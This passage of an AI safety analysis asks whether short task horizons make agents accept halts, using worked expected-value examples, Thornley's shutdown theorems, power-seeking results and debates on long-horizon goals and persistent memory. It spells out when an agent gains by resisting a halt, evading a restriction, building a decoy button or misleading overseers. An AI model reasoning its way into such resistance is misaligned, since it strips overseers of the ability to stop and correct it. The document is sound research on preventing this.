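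The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose someone tries to halt an agent that has *R* hours of work left and values each of them at 1. If it complies, it gets nothing more. Resisting takes an hour and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the agent works for the remaining *R* − 1 hours, and if it fails, the agent suffers a penalty of 10. The expected gain from resisting is

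0.5 × (*R* − 1) − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5(*R* − 1) − 5,

which is positive only when *R* is more than 11.

| Hours of work left | Expected gain from resisting | Penalty at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 7 |
| 40 | 14.5 | 39 |
| 120 | 54.5 | 119 |

The agent does better by complying when eight hours of work remain and by resisting when 40 remain, even though its goal, its chance of resisting successfully and the penalty are the same. A penalty that deters the agent therefore has to grow with the work remaining. Alternatively, people can make resistance less likely to succeed, for instance by checking on the agent more often. With a penalty of 10, the chance of success would have to be below about 20% with 40 hours left and below about 8% with 120.

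So in this example, the third premise is true only of short jobs. But even short jobs protect people only because there is also a penalty. Without one, the agent gains by resisting whenever more than an hour of work is left.

A failed attempt to resist penalizes an agent only if the agent cares about something besides its remaining work, such as not breaking a rule. An agent that cares only about that work loses all of it by complying, so a failed attempt can't leave it worse off. The second premise can fail too, because some resistance takes almost no time. For example, an agent can ignore a halt message and issue its next command.

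A longer horizon makes less difference to milder corrections. Suppose an engineer withdraws a permission, which reduces the value of the agent's remaining work, *R*, by a quarter. If the agent complies, it keeps 0.75*R*. If it tries to get around the restriction, it has a 50% chance of keeping *R* − 1, but otherwise the engineer shuts it down and it gets nothing. Complying is better however large *R* is, because a longer job increases what the agent would lose from a shutdown as well as what it loses from the restriction. The agent would need more than a 75% chance of success for resisting to be the better choice.

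### Work without a deadline

Some agents have no deadline to set their planning horizon. An agent that watches a company's servers for faults, for example, could run for years. One way to represent such an agent's horizon is with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an hour's work once for every hour of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the current hour counts as 1, the next as 0.9 and the one after that as 0.81.

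If the agent spends the current hour resisting and succeeds, its later work is worth *γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + …, or *γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. When *γ* is 0.9, this sum is 9, so the expected gain from resisting is 0.5 × 9 − 5 = −0.5, and the agent complies. When *γ* is 0.99, the sum is 99 and the expected gain is 44.5, so the agent resists.

The discount factor works like a deadline. All the agent's future work is worth 10 hours at a factor of 0.9 and 100 hours at 0.99. As before, the agent resists when the total exceeds 11 hours, so it resists at 0.99 but not at 0.9. On these numbers, an agent could run for years and still accept a halt at any point if its planning horizon stayed short.

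### When only the finished job counts

In both examples, the agent values each hour of work separately. The database migration is different because a company with half its invoices in each system may be worse off than if the agent had never started. Suppose the agent values the finished job at 40 and unfinished work at zero, and that resisting delays completion by an hour without reducing the job's value. The expected gain from resisting is then 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15, whether the agent has 40 hours of work left or one.

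The incentive to resist can even grow towards the end of the task. If each hour of work subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff, perhaps because it is trying to save computing time, then 40 remaining hours take away half the value of finishing, while one remaining hour takes away almost none. Discounting has a similar effect, because the payoff gets closer as the work proceeds. The table shows the expected gain from resisting in each case.

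| Hours left | Each hour valued at 1 | Only the finished job valued, at 40 | Finished job valued, each hour costs 0.5 | Finished job valued, discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14.5 | 15 | 4.5 | −4.7 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | −5 | 15 | 14.25 | 11.2 |

The last column is a problem for the short-horizon argument. With a discount factor of 0.9, the server-watching agent always complies, but an equally impatient agent that values the finished job complies at the start and resists near the end. Its short planning horizon prevents resistance only while the payoff is far away.

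So there are two opposite predictions about when in a run resistance should appear:

- If agents value the hours of work they have left, they should resist most at the start of a long job and least near the end.
- If they value the finished job, they should resist at least as much near the end as at the start, and more if the remaining work is costly or they discount the future.

Experimenters can compare these predictions by interrupting agents at different points in a task. If the prediction about finished jobs is right, an agent's incentive to resist would be strongest when the operator would lose the most work to a false alarm.

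An agent that values the finished job may also not mind who finishes it. If it complies with the halt and the company later resumes the work from a saved copy, the job still gets done. In the simplest version of the example, where resisting is worth 15, complying is better if the chance that the company resumes the work is above 37.5% (15 divided by 40), assuming that a failed attempt to resist would end the job for good. An agent that values being the one to do the work would not have this reason to comply.

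### Thornley's Third Theorem

These examples depend on particular numbers and on an agent that maximises expected value. Thornley's Third Theorem is a more general result about agents that will accept a loss now to influence a shutdown button later.

In the theorem, the agent takes one action per time step. Its utility at each step is a number representing how far it achieves its goals. A run is a list of these numbers, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets 6, then 2, and shuts down at the third step.

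The theorem covers agents that meet five conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- **Pareto Indifference.** Two runs are equally good to the agent if they have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. This excludes an agent that dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake.
- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means that a slight improvement to either would settle the choice.
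- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- **Patience.** The agent would give up an amount *e* at an earlier step to gain *k* times *e* at a later one. It would also refuse an extra *e* at the earlier step if that meant losing *l* times *e* at the later one.

The proof compares a full run with the same run cut short by a shutdown before the later step. Completeness leaves three possibilities.

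If the agent prefers the full run to the one cut short, then by Patience it likes a run with *e* less early on and *k* times *e* more later even better than the full run. By Transitivity, it prefers this run to the one cut short, so it will accept an early loss to prevent the shutdown.

If the agent prefers the run cut short, perhaps because it expects the rest to go badly, the argument works in reverse. A patient agent prefers the full run to a version with *e* more early on and *l* times *e* less later. It must therefore prefer the run cut short to that version, so it will give up *e* to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent between the full run and the one cut short, both results follow.

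A patient agent of this kind will therefore sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause a shutdown. The more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept for a given later gain.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it would rather find none now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next, and that it doesn't care whether it stays on for a step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, and it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. If someone is about to press the button at the second step, the agent will give up the 50 facts it could find now to stay on and find 101. This requires little patience, since the agent only has to value a fact at the next step about half as much as a fact now.

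Thornley's Second Theorem shows why it is hard to avoid this problem by making the agent indifferent to shutdown, at least when the agent can tell good work from bad. For example, an agent that can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one has six possible runs of each length. Among runs of the same length, it always prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six. In the other pairs it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

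### Why patience makes an agent useful

An agent with no patience would always choose whatever looked best at the next step. Thornley expects that such an agent would seem to people to be "flailing wildly", because a step lasts only as long as a single action. Even an agent that halved the value of a result for each step of delay would value a result ten steps away at about a thousandth of its full value.

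The migration requires far more patience than that. The agent has to back up the old database and write tests before it moves any records, and the company sees no benefit until Thursday. With an hourly discount factor of 0.9, the agent on Monday morning values Thursday's result at about one two-thousandth of its full value, so it would give up the migration for almost any small gain today. At 0.99, it values the result at almost half. In the server example, the agent complied at 0.9 and resisted at 0.99. Impatience would therefore make the agent easier to halt but nearly useless for the migration, which illustrates Thornley's point that "patience trades off against shutdownability".

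He considers training agents to be impatient by giving them lower rewards for later successes, and finds the idea promising. Developers wouldn't have to remove all patience, but they would need to make sure that tampering with the button always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to. More patient agents will give up more, so this becomes harder as agents become more useful.

Another approach is to train agents to dislike tampering, which would violate Pareto Indifference. Thornley worries that an agent could learn not to block a person's path to the button but still build a decoy button, mislead the person or get another agent to interfere. He also worries that even a general dislike of tampering may be too weak if the agent later finds an unusually valuable opportunity. In the first worked example, the penalty of 10 could represent such a dislike, and it was enough only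 up to 11 hours. Thornley instead proposes dropping Completeness.

Part of the short-horizon argument still holds despite the theorem, because an agent's concern for the future can end when its job does. Such an agent, whose concern would end with its job as BoMAI's ends with its episode, could be useful for long jobs and still accept retraining afterwards. But longer jobs would extend the period in which it has a reason to resist being halted.

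### How many goals favour staying on?

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences. Other researchers ask what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which is useful if nobody knows its goal.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues study agents that always act optimally in a simplified world. This world has a fixed number of states, the agent's actions determine the probability of reaching each one, and a reward function gives each state a number. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

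The proofs work by shuffling rewards among states and counting how often each action is best. Suppose an agent can shut down or move to any of three other states, and stays wherever it ends up. The four states have different rewards, and the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in only a quarter of the possible shuffles, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. Staying on is usually best because it gives the agent more states to choose from. With 99 other states, the agent avoids shutdown in 99% of shuffles.

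The general theorem covers much more complicated worlds, but it shows only that avoiding shutdown is best for most shufflings, without giving an exact fraction. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues show that an agent maximising its average reward will usually avoid dying immediately, even if its rewards have nothing to do with the game's score.

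Whether an agent favours keeping its options open depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. With a discount rate of 0 (the paper's term for what the earlier examples call a discount factor), the agent cares only about the next state. If it can either shut down or move to one other state, each choice is best in half the shufflings, no matter how much it could do later. But even slight foresight can favour keeping options open. The same paper contains a version of the result for every rate between 0 and 1, although it applies only to worlds with symmetries that are hard to satisfy.

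Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with a discount rate close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They caution that agents produced by training are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the proven result to many agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing an agent's goal can easily redirect its choices.

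Training makes some goals more likely than others, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal was to get the coin would therefore have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

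They then imagine such an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue into states it never met in training. Changing the rewards of those states leaves the goal just as consistent with the training record. If shutdown is best under a goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can revisit makes staying on better, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but the other state's reward on every visit. If *n* states can be swapped with shutdown in this way, avoiding shutdown is best under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training record, or 90% when there are nine such states.

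A state qualifies only if repeated visits to it add up to more than one visit after discounting, so the number of qualifying states depends on the discount factor. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, that state must be one step away at a discount factor of 0.5 per step, but it can be up to 22 steps away at 0.9 and up to 459 at 0.99. An agent that looks further ahead has more possible reasons to stay on.

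These percentages are not estimates of how often real agents will resist. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from all the goals that fit. Real training may favour some goals, such as the one the developer intended. They also assume that shutdown never occurred in training and that no reward is negative, so staying on never hurts. The proof therefore does not cover agents that are regularly shut down during training, though these agents might still behave differently in a situation unlike any they have met.

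### Do language-model agents have stable preferences?

All these results concern agents with stable preferences over outcomes, which agents built from language models may not have. Thornley assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by which other options are available. A language model given the same job in two differently worded prompts might act as if finishing mattered most in one case and as if obedience did in the other. If so, no single discount factor or value for the finished job would describe its behavior.

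In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument that AI agents will seek power. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". Some researchers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will do so, because agents that don't can be led into sure losses that training would penalise, but Tarsney doubts this. He also notes that earlier power-seeking theorems make specific assumptions about an agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a sum of separate, discounted rewards. His framework instead lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless something is known about its goal. He expects the usefulness of power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of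 gaining near-absolute power, which an agent running a billing migration does not have.

Even an agent with stable preferences may care about more than its job. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could see that resisting a halt would help it finish the migration and still comply because it values following instructions. In the worked example, that value would act as a large penalty for resisting. If the agent treated obedience as a rule it never breaks, no amount of remaining work would outweigh the penalty.

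Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Weak scruples might prevent that without stopping an agent from finishing one more batch after being told to halt. His evidence that language models have such scruples is also limited. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise an outrageous plan in conversation, which is much easier than accepting a halt 30 hours into a job.

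Retraining may change an agent's goal instead of interrupting its work. The usual argument is that an agent will protect its current goal, since a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a far-sighted agent could accept retraining without being irrational, but it would still have a reason to resist being halted in the middle of a job.

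The doubt about stable preferences also makes experiments harder to interpret. If agents don't weigh gains against costs, the amount of work left may make no difference to how often they resist. But it would also make no difference in the simplest version of the finished-job example, where the gain from resisting is 15 at every point in the run. A constant rate of resistance therefore couldn't show whether agents valued the finished job or weren't weighing gains against costs at all. Experimenters would also have to vary the value of finishing, or the penalty for resisting, and see whether the rate changed.

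Doubt about whether agents weigh gains against costs is not a reason to worry less about long tasks, because the argument that agents have less reason to resist correction on short tasks rests on the same assumption. An agent that doesn't weigh gains against costs might ignore an order to stop even with ten minutes of work left.

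## Whether training on longer tasks gives agents longer-term goals

The first premise of the short-horizon argument is that an agent cares only about what happens before its task or episode ends. Whether this is true depends partly on how developers train the agent, and training episodes may get longer as agents take on longer jobs. If an agent trained on week-long episodes cares about the whole week, the premise is still true but much less reassuring, and it is false if the agent also cares about what happens after the week.

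### Seeking reward within the week

Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, expects that training will by default produce agents that care only about what happens within the episode. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, speaking for himself and not the company, he said developers could easily train AI systems to be deceptive by accident. But he doesn't expect them to run reinforcement learning on year-long trajectories. His guess is "a week or a month at most", and he thinks the natural prediction is that a system trained this way learns to take any opportunity to get a high score by the end of that period. In his view, taking over the world would make sense only for a much longer-term goal.

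The time that long episodes take gives some support to his guess. If developers have to wait for a batch of episodes to finish before they adjust the model, week-long episodes allow about 52 adjustments a year and month-long ones allow 12. Running thousands of copies at once provides more data for each adjustment but doesn't increase the number of adjustments. Carlsmith notes the same difficulty with training a model to maximise a company's profit over a year, since there isn't time for many year-long attempts. OpenAI has written about models that may act for days or even weeks, but the episodes used to train them could be much shorter.

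Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks generalising to long ones, so he considers it plausible and worth a lot of effort to prevent. But he doesn't think people should expect it by default. He gives much the same answer about models that already cheat on tests. He thinks many of the published examples of scheming show a model playing an evil AI from science fiction, or protecting a value that may well be good.

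### Whether long tasks require wanting something

Nate Soares of MIRI sees a closer connection between long tasks and goals. His *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) starts from two observations about the language models of the time, that they did badly on long projects and that they didn't seem to want much. He claims that these are "more-or-less the same fact". By "wanting" he means only behaviour that brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it gets there however its opponent plays.

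His reason is that long tasks involve too many unexpected events for anyone to plan them fully in advance. If every step of a project could turn out in three ways, a plan for 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion branches. An agent has to see what happens and then find a new way to the same target. Suppose the migration agent discovers that a third of the invoices use an older date format. It can rewrite its conversion code, ask for help or restore a backup, but if it switches to another project, it won't finish the migration.

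Soares adds that the agent's target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends who admired them, and later invented birth control. He admits he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. The two claims together lead to his warning that, to an agent that is very good at getting past obstacles, a person trying to switch it off is "just another wrench" in its plans.

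In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this kind of wanting shouldn't worry people. A language model asked to achieve something will already suggest ways around obstacles, but if the prompt sets what the model wants, another prompt can change it. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on a want that people can neither control nor test for, and Christiano accused Soares of switching between these two meanings of "want". He expects more capable systems to want things, most likely reward or something that reliably accompanied it in training, but he attributes this to competence in general rather than to skill at long tasks.

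If Christiano is right about prompts, an engineer's message telling the migration agent to halt should replace its goal, provided the agent treats the message as a new instruction. By Tuesday, its record may contain hundreds of actions taken to carry out the first instruction and one line telling it to stop. An agent with a strong habit of overcoming obstacles could treat that line as an obstacle.

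Greenblatt replied in the same thread that an agent can serve a long-term goal without having one. In his example, an AI works on a six-month objective, and every hour a person rates how well its latest actions seem to serve that objective. Such an AI is more likely to want a good rating for the hour than the result at the end of six months. The raters have the long-term goal, much as a manager can get long-term results from a short-sighted employee. The port of Bun to Rust worked similarly, with Sumner responsible for the overall plan. Greenblatt accepts that an agent trained this way might perform worse than one trained on final results.

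One commenter who sided with Soares answered that a want set by a prompt is still a want. On this view, people should first agree that long tasks and wanting go together, and then ask whether the wants will remain visible and controllable. Both sides thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning could make the wants harder to see and control. Greenblatt wrote that his reassurance would no longer apply if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people or from human-designed software around the model. This exception matters more now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and to act as agents.

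The thread also shows how hard it is to test Soares's claim. One commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that beat a typical bookshop novel in at least half of blind comparisons. The commenter said such a system could probably be as tool-like as GPT-4, but others objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like".

A later review, which appears with Soares's essay, points out that a model that doesn't try hard to complete long projects disappoints investors and companies that want to sell agents, but reassures safety researchers who worry about them. If a company fixes this problem, it also removes the reason for reassurance. But the reviewer denies that the essay shows that disaster is likely, partly because, as Thorstad also argues, an agent's other values can outweigh its goal.

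Soares and Shah could both be right, because Soares's argument is about how firmly an agent holds on to its target during a task, while Shah's is about how far into the future the target extends. An agent might stubbornly pursue a target for a week and be indifferent to everything afterwards.

### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith distinguishes within-episode goals from beyond-episode goals. An agent has a within-episode goal if, in practice, it doesn't care about any consequences of its actions after the episode is over. The agent doesn't need to know what an episode is to have such a goal. For example, an agent that only wants each of its answers to be honest doesn't care what those answers lead to. An agent with a beyond-episode goal cares about some consequence after the episode ends.

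Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences that come too late to affect its reward, and it penalises a model that gives up reward to influence them. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The model gets a low score even if the letter is the better way to get the problem solved eventually.

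However, goals don't normally include a time limit. A model could naturally learn the goal "solve this problem" from such training, and it may still have that goal after the five minutes are up. Similarly, a migration agent may have the goal of making the invoices correct, without favouring correctness on Thursday over correctness a year later. Training won't penalise this indifference as long as the agent never has to choose between the two.

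Carlsmith describes three ways in which a beyond-episode goal could develop:

- **Before the model understands that it is in training.** A model that doesn't know about other episodes has no occasion to distinguish between success now and success over all time, so it may learn the broader goal. Developers have a fairly good remedy. They can offer the model less reward now in exchange for more of what it wants later, and train against accepting the offer.
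- **After the model understands that it is in training.** A model trained to do science might come to want to understand as much of the universe as possible. Offering it a trade is less useful here, because the model could turn the offer down to hide its goal.
- **Because the goal itself improves the score.** A model with a long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. If this raised its reward, training would strengthen the goal.

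Carlsmith has doubts about the last of these. Training changes a model through tiny adjustments, and each one normally has to improve the reward. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and finds it hard to think of a tiny change to the man's brain that would make him care mainly about the distant future. He doesn't dismiss the possibility, because people also find it hard to believe that evolution could produce eyes in small steps.

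A model may also start with a mix of habits and impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants overall. Some people arrive at very long-term goals this way. Carlsmith points out that many others reflect and still choose short-term goals, and some hardly reflect at all.

### Counting in steps instead of hours

A model might track the length of an episode by its steps or by how much text it has produced, rather than by clock time. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a limit on steps may not correspond to any limit in hours.

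Suppose the migration agent trained on two-hour exercises that allowed 500 commands, and it learned to care about results up to 500 commands ahead. On the real job it spends most of its time waiting for records to copy, so 500 commands could take the whole three days. The agent would then care about the result on Thursday, whereas if it had learned to count hours, it would care only about results up to Monday morning. An agent might therefore learn to care about results days away without training on tasks that last days.

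### What longer episodes change

Carlsmith suspects that longer training episodes make a model at least somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it already has much of what it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition, for which he can't find a good justification, that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to drop the time limit altogether than one trained to care about five minutes. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to adopt goals with no time limit, whether episodes last five minutes or a month, because no episode can penalise it for ignoring events trillions of years from now.

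Developers can also reward short pieces of work according to how well they seem to serve a distant result, and they have a technical reason to do so. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, finds that a single reward at the end of a run becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as runs get longer. If the migration takes 2,000 commands and gets one score on Thursday, the simplest methods give equal credit to a careless deletion on Monday and a clever repair on Wednesday. Feedback on individual steps has therefore become central to the field.

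Greenblatt's example of hourly ratings relies on the same technique, which he finds reassuring. In Carlsmith's analysis, though, the model might learn either to please whoever rates the step, which is a within-episode goal, or to care about the distant result. In the second case, the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model looks. Ratings can also fail to distinguish goals that seem alike in the short term. A rater may be able to tell that a model's decisions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will harm other people along the way.

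### Agents trained at different lengths

To test Shah's prediction directly, researchers could train models that cheat for reward on two-hour tasks, give them week-long tasks, and check whether they accept a lower score on the first day for a higher total at the end of the week. Two experiments come close by varying the length of training, but they measure how long agents keep going, not their goals.

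*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents trained with a short limit often stopped too soon in later tests, even when they had far more steps available. They seem to have learned in training how long to work, and then kept to that length when the limit was higher, which is mild support for the first premise. Agents trained with the 20-step limit learned more slowly and behaved more erratically. They eventually did better on complicated sites that they had to explore, but the limit made little difference on simpler ones.

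*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found the opposite problem in agents that work through a command line. It compared four training lengths, the longest four times the shortest. Agents trained at the shortest length gave up too early, and those trained at the longest carried on too long. On one task, agents trained at half the maximum length succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work per attempt, while those trained at the full length succeeded in three of eight and averaged about 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few to show much about success rates, but a similar pattern appeared across the tasks. Among successful runs, 89% finished within 20 rounds when agents were trained at half the maximum length, compared with 81% when they were trained at the full length.

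When asked to write a small program that collects data from a web page, the agents trained longest often got a version working, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. The same persistence helped them on tasks where they had to recover from errors. Nobody tried to stop these agents, so the results don't show how they would have reacted. They did keep working when stopping would have been better, but an agent could do this without any long-term goal.

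### Whether failures on longer tasks have a direction

An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail in more consistent ways than one with no stable goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this difference to study how models fail as they reason for longer and take more actions. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They usually ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

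error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The paper calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

For coding tasks, the researchers scored the model's code on each of a set of tests, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a given test with probability *p*, the error on that test is 1 − *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is *p*. The incoherence on a test is 0 if the code always fails it and 0.9 if the code fails it one time in ten. High incoherence on these tasks therefore means that most of the model's failures are on tests it usually passes.

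The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software projects, and answered questions meant to reveal dangerous tendencies. In every setting, errors were more incoherent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. For example, when asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

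Long reasoning could simply be a sign of a hard question. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each question or coding task at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

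Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This would support Shah's side, but several critics think the conclusion goes too far. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would fit the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that a single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

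The objection about definitions is especially important for correction. An agent might accept a halt in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth carefully plan a way around it and carry out the plan. If accepting the halt counts as a pass, the agent's incoherence is 0.9, the same as if it had ignored the halt one time in ten because of a random slip. The measure compares separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent was pursuing a goal within any one of them. An agent that evades a halt in only a tenth of its runs is still a serious problem for its operator.

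The experiments also provide little evidence about the reward hacking that Shah expects by default, because the rewards in these tasks matched what people wanted fairly well, in the researchers' judgement. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong reward more reliably. The models are also old by now, since Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025. Repairing one fault in a software project is also a much smaller job than the migration.

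Their results are also compatible with Soares's claim, since he would expect a model that fails at long tasks to lack a steady target. The researchers point out that random errors build up over a run unless something corrects them. When they averaged a model's answers over several attempts, variance fell inversely with the number of attempts, to about one thirty-second with 32 attempts. Averaging isn't possible for a task that can only be done once, such as migrating a live database. To finish such a task, an agent has to notice its own mistakes and get back on course, an ability Soares associates with wanting.

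### Concern for a week and concern without end

Shah's argument is about agents that might try to take over the world, and it is much less reassuring about a halt in the middle of a job. Suppose training produces the agent he predicts, one that wants the highest possible score by the end of the week. A halt on the second day would deprive it of most of the week's reward, and the time left would be far longer than the 11 hours at which resisting became worthwhile in the earlier worked example. The third premise would therefore be false for this agent, even though the first would be true. Carlsmith adds that a reward-seeking model with month-long episodes would have an incentive to help take control of the reward process itself if doing so would increase its reward within the month.

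This agent would still have no reason to resist retraining after the week was over. Developers could also deliberately train it to care about shorter periods, an approach called myopic training.

Concern without any time limit requires a further step, such as one of Carlsmith's three routes or the generalisation that Shah considers plausible. Even then, the goal might be modest. An agent that wanted one company's invoices to stay correct forever would gain little from controlling anything beyond the billing system, though it could still have a reason to interfere with retraining that would make it careless about invoices. A large-scale grab for power would make sense only if the goal were ambitious as well as long-lasting, and longer episodes alone don't make a goal ambitious.

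## What persistent memory does to the short-horizon argument

An agent's job can go on for days even if the agent cares about nothing beyond its current session, because the software around the model stores notes and summaries that the model reads in later sessions. This persistent memory is a problem for the first premise of the short-horizon argument, which assumes that nothing of the agent's goal remains after a session ends.

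### Context windows, summaries and notes

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has 400,000. During a run, the model can use only the text in its window and what it learned in training.

Long runs fill the context window, and the usual remedy is compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as summarising a conversation that is close to the limit and starting a new window with the summary. The model doing the task usually writes the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is unavailable to the model in later steps of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens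 in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and OpenAI's models went through it 15 to 28 times per run on average.

Agents can also keep notes outside the context window. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that played Pokémon for thousands of steps, keeping maps and tallies that it read after each reset to continue the game. On large jobs, helper agents work in their own context windows and often return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

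Whether an instruction lasts therefore depends on where someone put it. The table shows how this works in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

| Where the instruction is | Who writes it | After compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) | Mainly the developer | Reloaded | Loaded |
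| Main project file, CLAUDE.md | The user's team | Reloaded | Loaded |
| Auto memory | Claude | Reloaded | First 200 lines or 25 kilobytes loaded |
| CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder | The user's team | Reloaded only when Claude next opens a matching file | Loaded when Claude opens files there |
| Message in the conversation | The user | Kept only if the summary includes it | Absent |

### An agent that restarts every hour

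Suppose the company runs its billing migration as 72 one-hour sessions. The agent starts each session with an empty context window and first reads a file that lists the finished tables and ends with the line "Finish the migration; do not let the job be cancelled." It updates the list before the session ends. On Tuesday afternoon, with 42 hours of work left, an engineer tells the agent to stop.

Is the agent's horizon one hour or three days? That depends on what it does with the last line of the file. With the numbers from the earlier worked example (an hour to resist, a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 10 for failure), three agents could read the same file and have different incentives:

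- **An agent that values only this hour's work.** Its expected gain from resisting is −5, so it complies. It knows about the other hours but doesn't care about them.
- **An agent that adopts the goal in the file.** It values all 42 hours, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 41 − 5 = 15.5, and it resists. Its planning horizon is as long as the job, although no session lasts more than an hour.
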